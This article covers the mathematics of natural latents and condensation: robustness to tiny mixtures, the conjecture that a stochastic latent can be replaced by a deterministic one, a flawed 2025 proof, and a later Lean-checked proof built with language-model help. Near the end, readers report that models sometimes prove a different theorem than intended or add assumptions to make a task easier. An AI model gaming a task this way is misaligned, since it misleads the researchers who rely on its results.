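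Longer strings can make the gap arbitrarily large. For strings of N bits, suppose Alice assigns probability 1/(log₂ N)² to the channel working and Bob assigns 1/N². As N grows, the divergences and the errors of both latents tend to zero, while the gap, about N/(log₂ N)² bits, keeps growing. So no function of the divergence alone can bound the difference in bits between approximate natural latents.

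This is the alphabet-size effect again, in which a rare event with many possible values dominates an average in bits. Under P, G is "broken" in 4,999 cases out of 5,000, and in those cases Bob's constant is just as good. The two agents' concepts nearly always match, so the gap matters only to someone who cares about the exceptions.

With small alphabets even the gap in bits is limited. Suppose X₁ has k possible values and the agents' distributions are at a total variation distance τ. By the continuity of conditional entropy, the mediation error of Bob's latent under P exceeds its error under Q by at most

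2(τ log₂ k + h(τ)),

where h is again the entropy of a biased coin. If X₁ is a single coin toss and the divergence is 0.0001 bit, the increase is at most 0.12 bit. For million-bit strings, the same formula allows more than 10,000 bits.

### Looking for a more robust latent

The tiny-mixtures post considers three possible solutions. One could measure closeness by something other than KL divergence, but the post expresses reluctance to do this, citing a hope of connecting the theory with thermodynamics. One could assume a single true distribution that both agents know only in part, and require their latents to be natural under that distribution. Or one could look for natural latents that change less when the distribution changes.

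The post's third approach uses resampling. Its latent X′ is a fresh draw of each observation from its distribution given all the others. In the original example, Alice's X′ is nearly always two copies of the transmitted string, and Bob's is nearly always two random strings. The two versions of X′ still differ by about a million bits in how much information they contain about the observations, but the agents now agree, to within about 100 bits on average, on what a given value of X′ implies.

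A later addition to the post proves a related bound for all distributions. For n observations X = (X₁, …, Xₙ), averaging over X under P,

E[D(P(X′|X) || Q(X′|X))] ≤ n · D(P||Q).

The n components of X′ are independent given X, so the left side is a sum of n divergences. By the chain rule, each equals D(P||Q) minus the divergence between the agents' distributions of the other n − 1 observations, so each is at most D(P||Q) and the sum is at most n D(P||Q). According to the post, the factor n is mediocre and a better proof could probably reduce it. The factor matters little with only two observations. For the agents who are 0.007 bit apart, the two ways of drawing X′ differ by at most 0.015 bit.

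However, both agents can resample in nearly the same way and still get a poor latent. In the example with 0.007 bit, Alice's X′ is nearly always noise, like Bob's, so under P it leaves almost all of the 200 bits unexplained, while the latent G leaves practically none. The post assumed that resampling always gives a nearly optimal natural latent, but this example shows that it doesn't when errors are measured by KL divergence.

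The latent G is also a better choice in the original 50-bit example. It is the same function of the observations for both agents, and each agent's errors are at most about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ bit, far below the 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the table. Even someone who thinks the channel is equally likely to be working or broken can use G with redundancy errors of only one bit.

*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) studies latents that stay natural across several distributions. Its motivating question was what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car. The theorem concerns a mixture of distributions P₁, P₂, … over the same observations, with weights α₁, α₂, …, and one latent attached to all of them by the same conditional distribution. If the latent is natural to within ε for every choice of weights, it is natural to within ε for each component, because one can put all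 the weight on that component.

A second version starts from a single mixture. The redundancy error of a mixture is at least the weighted average of its components' errors, so the error under Pₖ is at most ε/αₖ. If a component has weight 2⁻⁵⁰ and ε is 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, its error can be as large as a million bits. Alice's original latent has exactly this error if the channel is broken.

The mediation error of a mixture can be smaller than that of every component, so the theorem also assumes that the error's gradient with respect to the weights is locally zero. The gradient must be zero over a range of weights, not just at one point. Suppose two fair coins always agree under P₁ and always disagree under P₂. In an equal mixture the coins are independent, so a constant mediates perfectly, and the gradient is zero because the error is at its minimum. But under either component the constant has an error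 of 1 bit. For finite alphabets, the error is an analytic function of the weights, so if its gradient is zero throughout a range of weights, the error is the same for all weights and the latent mediates equally well under every component.

A version of natural latents that measures information by shortest program length avoids the problem in another way. Replacing one agent's programming language with the other's changes each length by at most a fixed, though possibly large, number of bits, so the disagreement adds only a bounded amount to the errors.

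### Should concepts survive decisive evidence?

Some readers of *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* doubted that the example shows a defect. One imagined a clever experiment that decides between two competing theories of the brain. A researcher who reads the result takes in only a few bits of decisive information, but may reorganise their understanding of the whole subject. Similarly, someone who learns that a channel is broken should stop thinking of its output as a copy of its input. Another comment compared such changes to phase transitions, which one should expect, though preferably only at rare points.

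The reader who gave the brain example also questioned whether a sensible agent would derive one latent from a mixture of incompatible hypotheses. People usually keep a separate set of concepts for each hypothesis and try to find out which is right. The latent G has this form, since it records whether the channel worked and includes the transmitted string only if it did.

*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* (2024) calls tiny mixtures the main remaining loophole in the argument for natural latents, but points out that agents who predict different things can in principle settle their difference by experiment. This works well in the 50-bit example, where one transmission is enough. It helps less when Alice and Bob are 0.007 bit apart, because even if Alice is right, they would have to wait about 5,000 transmissions on average to see the channel work once. Until then, though, the difference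 between their concepts would not affect how well they explain what they see.

### Condensation

A natural latent is one variable that accounts for everything a set of observations shares. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation divides the shared information among many latents, each of which contributes to a particular group of observations. *Condensation* (2025) compares the theory to an information desk where clerks fetch every notebook tagged for any of a visitor's questions. The notebooks are well organised when the clerks carry as little text as possible.

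*Elementary condensation* (2026) gives a small example. A fair coin toss picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then chosen from two options on that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". If each word is stored separately in 2 bits, looking up the first two requires reading 4 bits. Their joint entropy is 3 bits, because they share a topic. If the topic is instead stored once, as a latent that contributes to all three words, and each word has a private latent for the remaining choice, looking up the two words takes exactly 3 bits.

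Eisenstat defines the conditioned score of a group of observations as the sum of the entropies of all latents that contribute to any of them. Each latent's entropy is conditional on the latents above it, which contribute to the same observations and to others as well. The score is never below the group's joint entropy, and a condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every group. In a perfect condensation, one can compute each latent from any single observation it contributes to, as one can read the topic from any of the three words.

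Some data have no perfect or even nearly perfect condensation. One example is two independent coin tosses and a record of whether they agree, since any two of these variables are independent but all three together are not.

Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same observations must agree. Any latent, together with all the latents above it, determines the corresponding collection in the other condensation. When the scores are only nearly perfect, some information may end up in neighbouring latents. The approximate theorem therefore bounds the uncertainty about a latent given a somewhat larger collection from the other condensation. If the latents violate the required independences, the resulting conditional mutual informations add to the bound.

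*A summary of condensation* (March 2026) relates natural latents to condensation. A natural latent with error ε gives a condensation with error at most 2ε, in which the latent contributes to all observations and each observation is its own private latent. In the other direction, all the latents that contribute to more than one observation together form a weak natural latent, which one can recover from the remaining observations after dropping any one. It is a natural latent in the usual sense if no smaller group of the observations shares additional information. The exact agreement theorem for natural latents is then a special case of the one for condensations.

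*Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (July 2026) linearly relates the scores to the two properties behind the agreement theorem. If the relevant scores exceed the joint entropies by at most ε, the observations determine the latents to within ε, and the required independences hold to within ε. The converse needs a stronger assumption about reconstruction, and its error also grows with the number of latents.

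In *Research directions in condensation* (July 2026), Eisenstat proposes a weaker condition, under which each latent need only be recoverable from any sufficiently large group of the observations it contributes to. For example, if each observation is the sum of rolls of two biased dice, one sum gives little information about either bias, but many sums determine both quite well. Natural latents require grouping the rolls into two large batches, while condensation can keep the observations separate. Two such condensations still agree in the sense that each latent in one is determined by a small set of latents in the other. If different latents also contribute to sufficiently different groups of observations, the latents of the two condensations correspond one to one. Eisenstat writes that the theory still needs examples that are less artificial. *Elementary condensation* applied the scores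 to features of the language model GPT-2 small, but did not test whether two good condensations agree.

These agreement theorems also assume that both models have the same distribution over the observations. Turning Alice's and Bob's latents for the original channel into condensations at most doubles their errors, to about 2 × 10⁻⁹ bit, but the latents that contribute to both input and output still differ by a million bits.

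## From stochastic to deterministic latents

In an example from a reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), the temperature in a bathroom affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether the bather gets goosebumps. Once the temperature is known, the mirror gives almost no information about the goosebumps, and once the mirror has been seen, the goosebumps add almost nothing about the temperature. The temperature is therefore a stochastic natural latent. But neither observation determines it, so Wentworth and Lorell's translation bound, which requires small errors on the stricter deterministic conditions, does not apply. A coarser variable, whether the temperature is in the range at which the mirror fogs, does work as a deterministic latent, provided the goosebumps start at about the same temperature.

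In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that a stochastic latent can always be replaced by a deterministic one. For observations X and Y, a latent L has the mediation error I(X;Y|L) and the stochastic redundancy errors I(L;X|Y) and I(L;Y|X). The deterministic version replaces the last two with H(L|Y) and H(L|X). An observation "determines" the latent here only in the sense that the conditional entropy is small, as *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* points out. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever some latent has stochastic errors of at most ε, some latent has deterministic errors of at most a small multiple of ε, such as 2ε or 3ε. The multiple had to be the same for all distributions and all ε, large or small.

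A proof of the conjecture would have removed an awkward assumption from the translation theorem, which required two agents' stochastic latents to be independent given the observations. The theorem doesn't need this assumption for deterministic latents, but without the conjecture, such latents might have been too rare to matter.

### Easy without noise

If all the stochastic errors are zero, the double Markov theorem implies that L depends on the observations only through their block in the probability table. Since L also mediates exactly, X and Y are independent within each block. The block label is therefore an exact deterministic natural latent, and anything else in L is irrelevant noise.

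When every combination of values is possible, there is only one block, so its label carries no information. An obvious alternative is to round a noisy latent, such as the bias of a coin tossed in two batches. Rounding lowers the redundancy errors but raises the mediation error, so this approach requires a proof that some degree of rounding always keeps both kinds of error small.

For two Gaussian readings, X and Y, that almost agree, the best latent is noisy and has three stochastic errors of about 0.208 bit each, or 0.62 bit in total. A deterministic alternative is to round X by dividing the scale into equal intervals and recording only which one contains it. Narrow intervals leave much uncertainty about the record given Y, while wide ones leave the readings sharing much information within each interval. The best width is about 3.6 times the root-mean-square difference between the readings.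 At that width, Y leaves 0.72 bit of uncertainty about the interval and the readings still share 0.53 bit given the interval, for a total of 1.25 bits, about twice that of the noisy latent.

### The proof of August 2025

Wentworth and Lorell published a proof in two posts in August 2025 and closed the bounty. The factor was 9.

The first post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025), studies a classical recovery map that discards L and draws a replacement L′ from P(L|Y). Once Y is known, X adds nothing about L′, so one redundancy error drops to zero. One would expect the other to stay small too if X and Y give nearly the same information about L. The post claimed that if both errors of L are at most ε, then I(L′;Y|X) is at most 9ε. The argument has three steps.

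1. Shrink the errors. Let a new latent equal L with probability p and otherwise be a blank symbol. Every redundancy error is then exactly p times as large, both before and after resampling. If any distribution violated the bound, another would violate it with errors as small as one likes, so it is enough to prove the bound for tiny errors.
2. Replace the divergence by a distance. If P and Q are nearly equal, their KL divergence, with natural logarithms, is about twice the sum of (√P − √Q)². This sum, the squared Hellinger distance, is the ordinary squared distance between two vectors, so the triangle inequality applies to its square root.
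3. Add three distances. P(L|Y) is within √(ε/2) of P(L|X,Y), which is within √(ε/2) of P(L|X). This in turn is within √(ε/2) of the average of P(L|Y) over the values of Y that go with X. The total is 3√(ε/2), and twice its square is 9ε.

The second post used the fact that drawing L′ from P(L|Y) produces the same joint distribution as keeping L and drawing a new X from P(X|Y). Applying the resampling theorem with X and L exchanged therefore bounds the mediation error by 9ε as well. The post then improved L′ until no error could fall without another rising. At such an optimum, according to the proof, any two latent values that can occur with the same Y imply the same distribution for X. Merging two such values does not increase any error. After all the mergers, Y determines the latent, and the three deterministic errors are 9ε, 9ε and 0.

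### A ratio that shrinking does not change

Jeremy Gillen, one of the first readers, commented that the shrinking step "feels like magic". He and Alfred Harwood tried to improve the factor of 9 and, after about 20 hours of work on the proof, found that its second step fails. They explain the flaw in the discussion below *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*.

The second-order approximation requires the ratio P/Q to be close to 1 for every outcome. Shrinking makes the informative outcomes rare under both distributions but leaves P/Q unchanged for them. If an outcome is a hundred times as likely under P as under Q, the KL divergence stays 2.2 times as large as the approximation predicts, however rare the outcome becomes. If it is a million times as likely, the factor is 6.4. Wentworth first replied that the neglected third-order term goes to zero. It does, but no faster than the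 terms that the proof keeps.

The theorem is also false. Gillen and Harwood found a distribution for which resampling raises the error by a factor of more than ten. Soon afterwards, with Lorell's help, they found families of distributions in which that factor grows without limit.

A fire alarm is a simple case of this kind. Each day has a fire with probability a and a false alarm with probability a, and the alarm, Y, goes off whenever there is a fire. Let X record whether there was a fire, and let L be a copy of X. L mediates perfectly between X and Y, and X determines L. The only error is I(L;X|Y) = 2a bits, because the alarm goes off with probability 2a and each time leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether there was a fire.

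Drawing L′ from P(L|Y) amounts to tossing a coin at each alarm, so L′ indicates a fire on half of the false-alarm days. An alarm is very unlikely when there is no fire, so by revealing the alarm on those days, L′ provides about log₂(1/a) bits of information. The error I(L′;Y|X) is therefore about a · (½ log₂(1/a) + 0.22) bits.

| Probability of a fire, a | Error after resampling, relative to the error before |
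|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2.6 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 5.1 |
| 10⁻¹² | 10 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 83 |

The claimed theorem assumed positive probabilities, but replacing the zeros with small enough positive numbers hardly changes these ratios. The mediation error of L′ equals its redundancy error, so the original latent's perfect mediation doesn't help. This example doesn't refute the conjecture itself, since L is already a deterministic natural latent with a total error of 2a.

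Such cases are easy to miss in numerical tests. When Wentworth and Lorell searched for the worst case, they found that resampling multiplied the sum of the two errors by at most about 4. Both teams had seen larger ratios in distributions with nearly all their probability on one outcome, but had blamed rounding errors. Gillen spent a day looking for a bug in his code before his team switched to high-precision arithmetic.

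### Averages over the original distribution

A weaker statement about resampling is true. Replace P(L|X,Y) with P(L|Y), then average that over the values of Y that go with X. In the resulting distribution R, the latent depends only on X. Wentworth and Lorell proved, after an exchange with a language model, that

D(P||R) ≤ I(L;X|Y) + I(L;Y|X).

The proof splits D(P||R) into two parts. The first is the average divergence of P(L|X,Y) from P(L|X), which equals I(L;Y|X). The second is the average divergence of P(L|X) from R(L|X). P(L|X) is an average of P(L|X,Y) over Y, and R(L|X) is an average of P(L|Y) with the same weights. Averaging both distributions this way cannot increase the divergence, so the second part is at most I(L;X|Y).

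For the fire alarm, D(P||R) is about 1.72a, within the bound of 2a. This divergence is an average over P, the original distribution. Under P, the latent never indicates a fire that did not happen, so the large surprise on false-alarm days does not count. The failed theorem averaged over the resampled distribution, in which such days do occur. Wentworth and Lorell hoped to extend the bound to arbitrary diagrams, but Lorell found numerical counterexamples to the most general form.

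Another way out is to change the measure of error. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, uses

JS(P,Q) = ½ D(P||M) + ½ D(Q||M),

where M is the midpoint of P and Q. If a fair coin decides which of the two distributions a sample comes from, this is the information the sample gives about the coin. It never exceeds one bit, and its square root satisfies the triangle inequality, which KL divergence does not.

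Let e_X and e_Y be the errors, in this measure, of treating L as dependent on X alone and on Y alone, and let e_M be the mediation error. Resampling L from Y makes the second error zero, and the other two become at most

(2√e_Y + √e_X)² and (2√e_Y + √e_M)².

If all three errors start at ε, both bounds are 9ε, the same factor as in the failed proof. The proof again adds three distances, but it no longer needs an approximation. For the fire alarm, resampling from Y replaces an error of 0.62a on one side with one of 0.56a on the other, however small a is.

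This does not fix the translation theorem, whose errors are measured in bits of entropy. With large alphabets, two distributions can have a tiny Jensen–Shannon divergence and a huge KL divergence. One reader of Lorell's post also defended KL divergence, arguing that it measures how much worse a mind predicts or compresses the world with the wrong model, and that minds should prefer concepts that keep this loss small. Lorell left open which measure is right for latents.

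### A search for the worst case

Gillen and Harwood then worked on the conjecture itself. In January 2026 they reported that they could not prove or refute it, but that it was probably true. For a given joint distribution of X and Y, they searched numerically for the latent with the lowest total stochastic error and the one with the lowest total deterministic error, and compared the totals.

Their main family consists of two fair bits that differ with probability q. If q is above one quarter, a constant is the best latent, whether stochastic or deterministic. Below that, the best stochastic latent they found, L, usually copies the bits if they agree and is a fair coin toss if they differ. The ratio of the best deterministic latent's total error to L's peaks at 1.82, when q is about 0.11. At that point L miscopies agreeing bits about 5% of the time. Its mediation error is 0.07 bit and each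 redundancy error is 0.10 bit, for a total of 0.275, compared with 0.5 for the best deterministic latent.

Three deterministic latents are available for every distribution:

- a constant, whose only error is I(X;Y),
- a copy of X, whose only error is H(X|Y),
- a copy of Y, whose only error is H(Y|X).

For the two fair bits, the smallest of these three totals is the lowest possible. At q = 0.11 all three equal half a bit, and the ratio peaks there because at least one of them is smaller on either side. Another latent can be better for minimizing the largest error instead of the total. Recording whether both bits are 1 leaves 0.25 bit of uncertainty given either observation and a mediation error of 0.01 bit. The total is slightly more than half a bit, but the largest single error is half as large.

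A stochastic latent can have an error far below that of all three simple candidates, so choosing the best of the three is not enough to prove the general result. Suppose X and Y are strings of 2k random bits that agree in their first halves and are independent in their second halves. The shared half is an exact deterministic natural latent, while each of the three candidates has an error of k bits. A general proof must therefore build a latent that fits the distribution.

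Gillen and Harwood also tried to treat a noisy latent as a random mixture of deterministic ones. By convexity, the mixture's redundancy error is at most the average of its components' errors, but proving the conjecture requires a lower bound. Reversed forms of the inequality exist, but they subtract a constant, so they give no useful bound as the errors approach zero.

Other distributions of two bits did not raise the peak, and a long search over variables with three values found ratios clustering around 1.79. The few larger ratios came from runs where the optimiser had stopped too early. The search was unreliable for larger alphabets, so the evidence for a universal constant was indirect. They suggested that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem in the next year or two.

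### The machine-checked proof

It took seven months. On 11 August 2026, Lorell published a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The theorem is that there is a constant C such that for any X and Y with finitely many values, some function F of the observations satisfies

I(X;Y|F) + H(F|X) + H(F|Y) ≤ C · [I(X;Y|L) + I(L;X|Y) + I(L;Y|X)]

for every latent L. The same F works for all L, and C does not depend on the alphabets. So the conjecture has a linear version with a universal constant, although the resampling step that was supposed to prove it has none.

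The first proof gave C = 1771, and later versions lowered it to 698 and then to 96. The two fair bits require C to be at least 1.82. Lorell's tests had suggested that the true value is about 1.84, but another researcher raised the lower bound to 1.948. Lorell hopes for a constant between 2 and 5.

For the theorem to guarantee a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 0.1 bit, the stochastic latent's total error must be below 0.00006 bit if the constant C is 1771, 0.001 if C is 96, and 0.05 if C is 2. For two fair bits, the better of a constant latent and a copy of one bit already has a total error of at most half a bit, so the theorem with C = 96 improves on these simple candidates only when the stochastic total is below about 0.005 bit. The theorem bounds only the sum of the errors, so if each stochastic error is at most ε, it guarantees only that each deterministic error is at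 most 3Cε, or 288ε for C = 96.

Researchers relied heavily on language models for these proofs. Lorell spent about a month testing ways to have them translate the mathematics into Lean and search for proofs. Another researcher had spent about two weeks prompting Anthropic's Claude Fable to prove the same result. It kept finding and repairing flaws in its argument, and he gave up before it had a complete formal proof. Claude Fable later lowered Lorell's constant to 698 with a proof that uses the maximal correlation between X and Y. Another contributor, helped mainly by OpenAI's GPT-5.6, proved a version for any number of observations, with a factor that depends on that number. This version covers latents recoverable from any single observation, latents that require all but one observation, and the cases in between.

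Lorell did not publish the proof in ordinary prose, and at the time had not studied closely how it worked. The proof therefore gives little insight into why the theorem holds or how to find F. The proof of a looser bound may also use steps that have little to do with the structure of the problem, which is one reason to look for a constant close to the true value.

A Lean check does not show that the formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that such a check is an important signal, but AI-generated code needs some tests first. One reader of Lorell's proof warned that an AI may prove something other than the intended theorem, and another had seen models add assumptions to make a task easier.

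A researcher had formalised the conjecture by hand before Lorell's announcement, which provided a good independent test. A small amount of connecting code now derives that statement from Lorell's files. The researcher also ran the result through a checker called comparator, which is harder to fool than Lean's standard check. Other readers inspected the definitions and found them correct. For the version with C = 698, Claude Opus 5 rebuilt the whole proof from a clean copy and confirmed that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms. It also found that the main theorem in the files still had the old constant of 1771, because the improved bound was in a separate statement.

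### Why the mediation error must be allowed to rise

One researcher wanted a stronger theorem in which the deterministic latent mediates at least as well as the stochastic one and only the redundancy errors are allowed to grow by a constant factor. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample to this version.

Let X be a fair bit and Y a copy of it that is wrong with probability q. The latent L reveals X with probability λ, independently of everything else, and is otherwise blank. Its errors are

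I(X;Y|L) = (1 − λ) · I(X;Y), I(L;X|Y) = λ · h(q), I(L;Y|X) = 0,

where h is the entropy of a biased coin. A deterministic replacement F must have a mediation error of at most (1 − λ) · I(X;Y), which rules out a constant.

Any non-constant function F of X and Y has a total redundancy error of at least h(q). The four combinations of X and Y form a square in which neighbouring corners differ in one bit. If F differs between two neighbouring corners, the bit they share does not determine F, and this adds h(q)/2 to the total error. A non-constant F must change at least twice around the square, which gives the bound of h(q). This bound is 1/λ times the error of L, and λ can be arbitrarily small.

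With q = 0.11 and λ = 0.01, L has a mediation error of 0.495 bit and a redundancy error of 0.005 bit. Any function that mediates at least as well as L has a redundancy error of at least 0.5 bit, which is at least 100 times that of L. But a constant has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is only 0.005 bit higher than L's. The two errors sum to 0.5 bit for both L and the constant.

L has an advantage because it can use a random coin to switch between a constant function and a copy of X, which a function of the observations cannot do. L's errors are then the corresponding averages of the errors of those two functions. Claude Opus 5 suggested another way to strengthen the theorem, which is to give the mediation error an arbitrary weight in both sums and require one constant to work for all weights. The Lean proof covers the case where the weight is 1.

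The same latent reveals a second error in the proof of August 2025, which relied on the claim that if one of a latent's redundancy errors is exactly zero, some deterministic latent is at least as good on all three errors. Here I(L;Y|X) is zero, so the replacement would have to be a function of X. The only options are a constant, which has a larger mediation error than L, and a copy of X, which has a larger redundancy error. (The proof assumed that all combinations of values have positive probability. This holds if L occasionally gives the wrong value of X, and the conclusion is the same.) The merging argument works only for latents that minimise a weighted sum of the three errors with positive weights, and some optimal latents with a zero error don't minimise any such sum. So even a correct resampling theorem would not have completed the proof.

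### Is there a largest redundant variable?

In May 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered another $500 for a related conjecture that drops mediation. Call a variable L redundant to within ε if I(L;X|Y) and I(L;Y|X) are both at most ε. They conjectured that there is always a maximal redundant variable Ω, which

- is nearly a function of X and Y,
- is itself nearly redundant,
- leaves X and Y with almost no further information about any variable that is redundant to within ε.

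All three errors were supposed to be small multiples of ε. In the exact case, Ω is the common part of X and Y. A proof with good enough bounds would also have settled the conjecture about natural latents.

A reader soon sketched a counterexample that uses many noisy pairs, and the double Markov theorem supplies the missing step. Let X be a list of N fair bits, and let Y be a copy in which each bit is wrong with probability 0.01. Each bit Xᵢ is redundant to within 0.081 bit, because Y leaves only that much uncertainty about it. If we allow Ω errors up to ten times as large, it can leave at most 0.81 bit of uncertainty about any Xᵢ.

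The redundancy errors of Ω over the N separate pairs add up to at most its overall redundancy error, which may not exceed 0.81 bit in either direction. So if N is large, Ω must be almost exactly redundant for a typical pair. The two bits of a noisy pair have no common part, so a variable that is exactly redundant for them carries no information about them. By the compactness argument, a variable that is almost exactly redundant carries almost none. Ω then leaves nearly a full bit of uncertainty about a typical Xᵢ, which is more than the 0.81 bit allowed.

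Lower error rates rule out larger factors in the same way. They also rule out any other bound that depends only on ε and goes to zero as ε does, so the conjecture is false in its original form. The theorem about natural latents avoids this problem because a single latent must account for the dependence in all N pairs, which makes the stochastic errors on the right-hand side grow with N as well.

The reader who proposed the counterexample suggested allowing Ω an error proportional to the information it shares with the observations. Matveev and Romashchenko's bounds for turning mutual information into a variable are similarly relative. It is still an open question whether a maximal redundant variable always exists under this weaker requirement.
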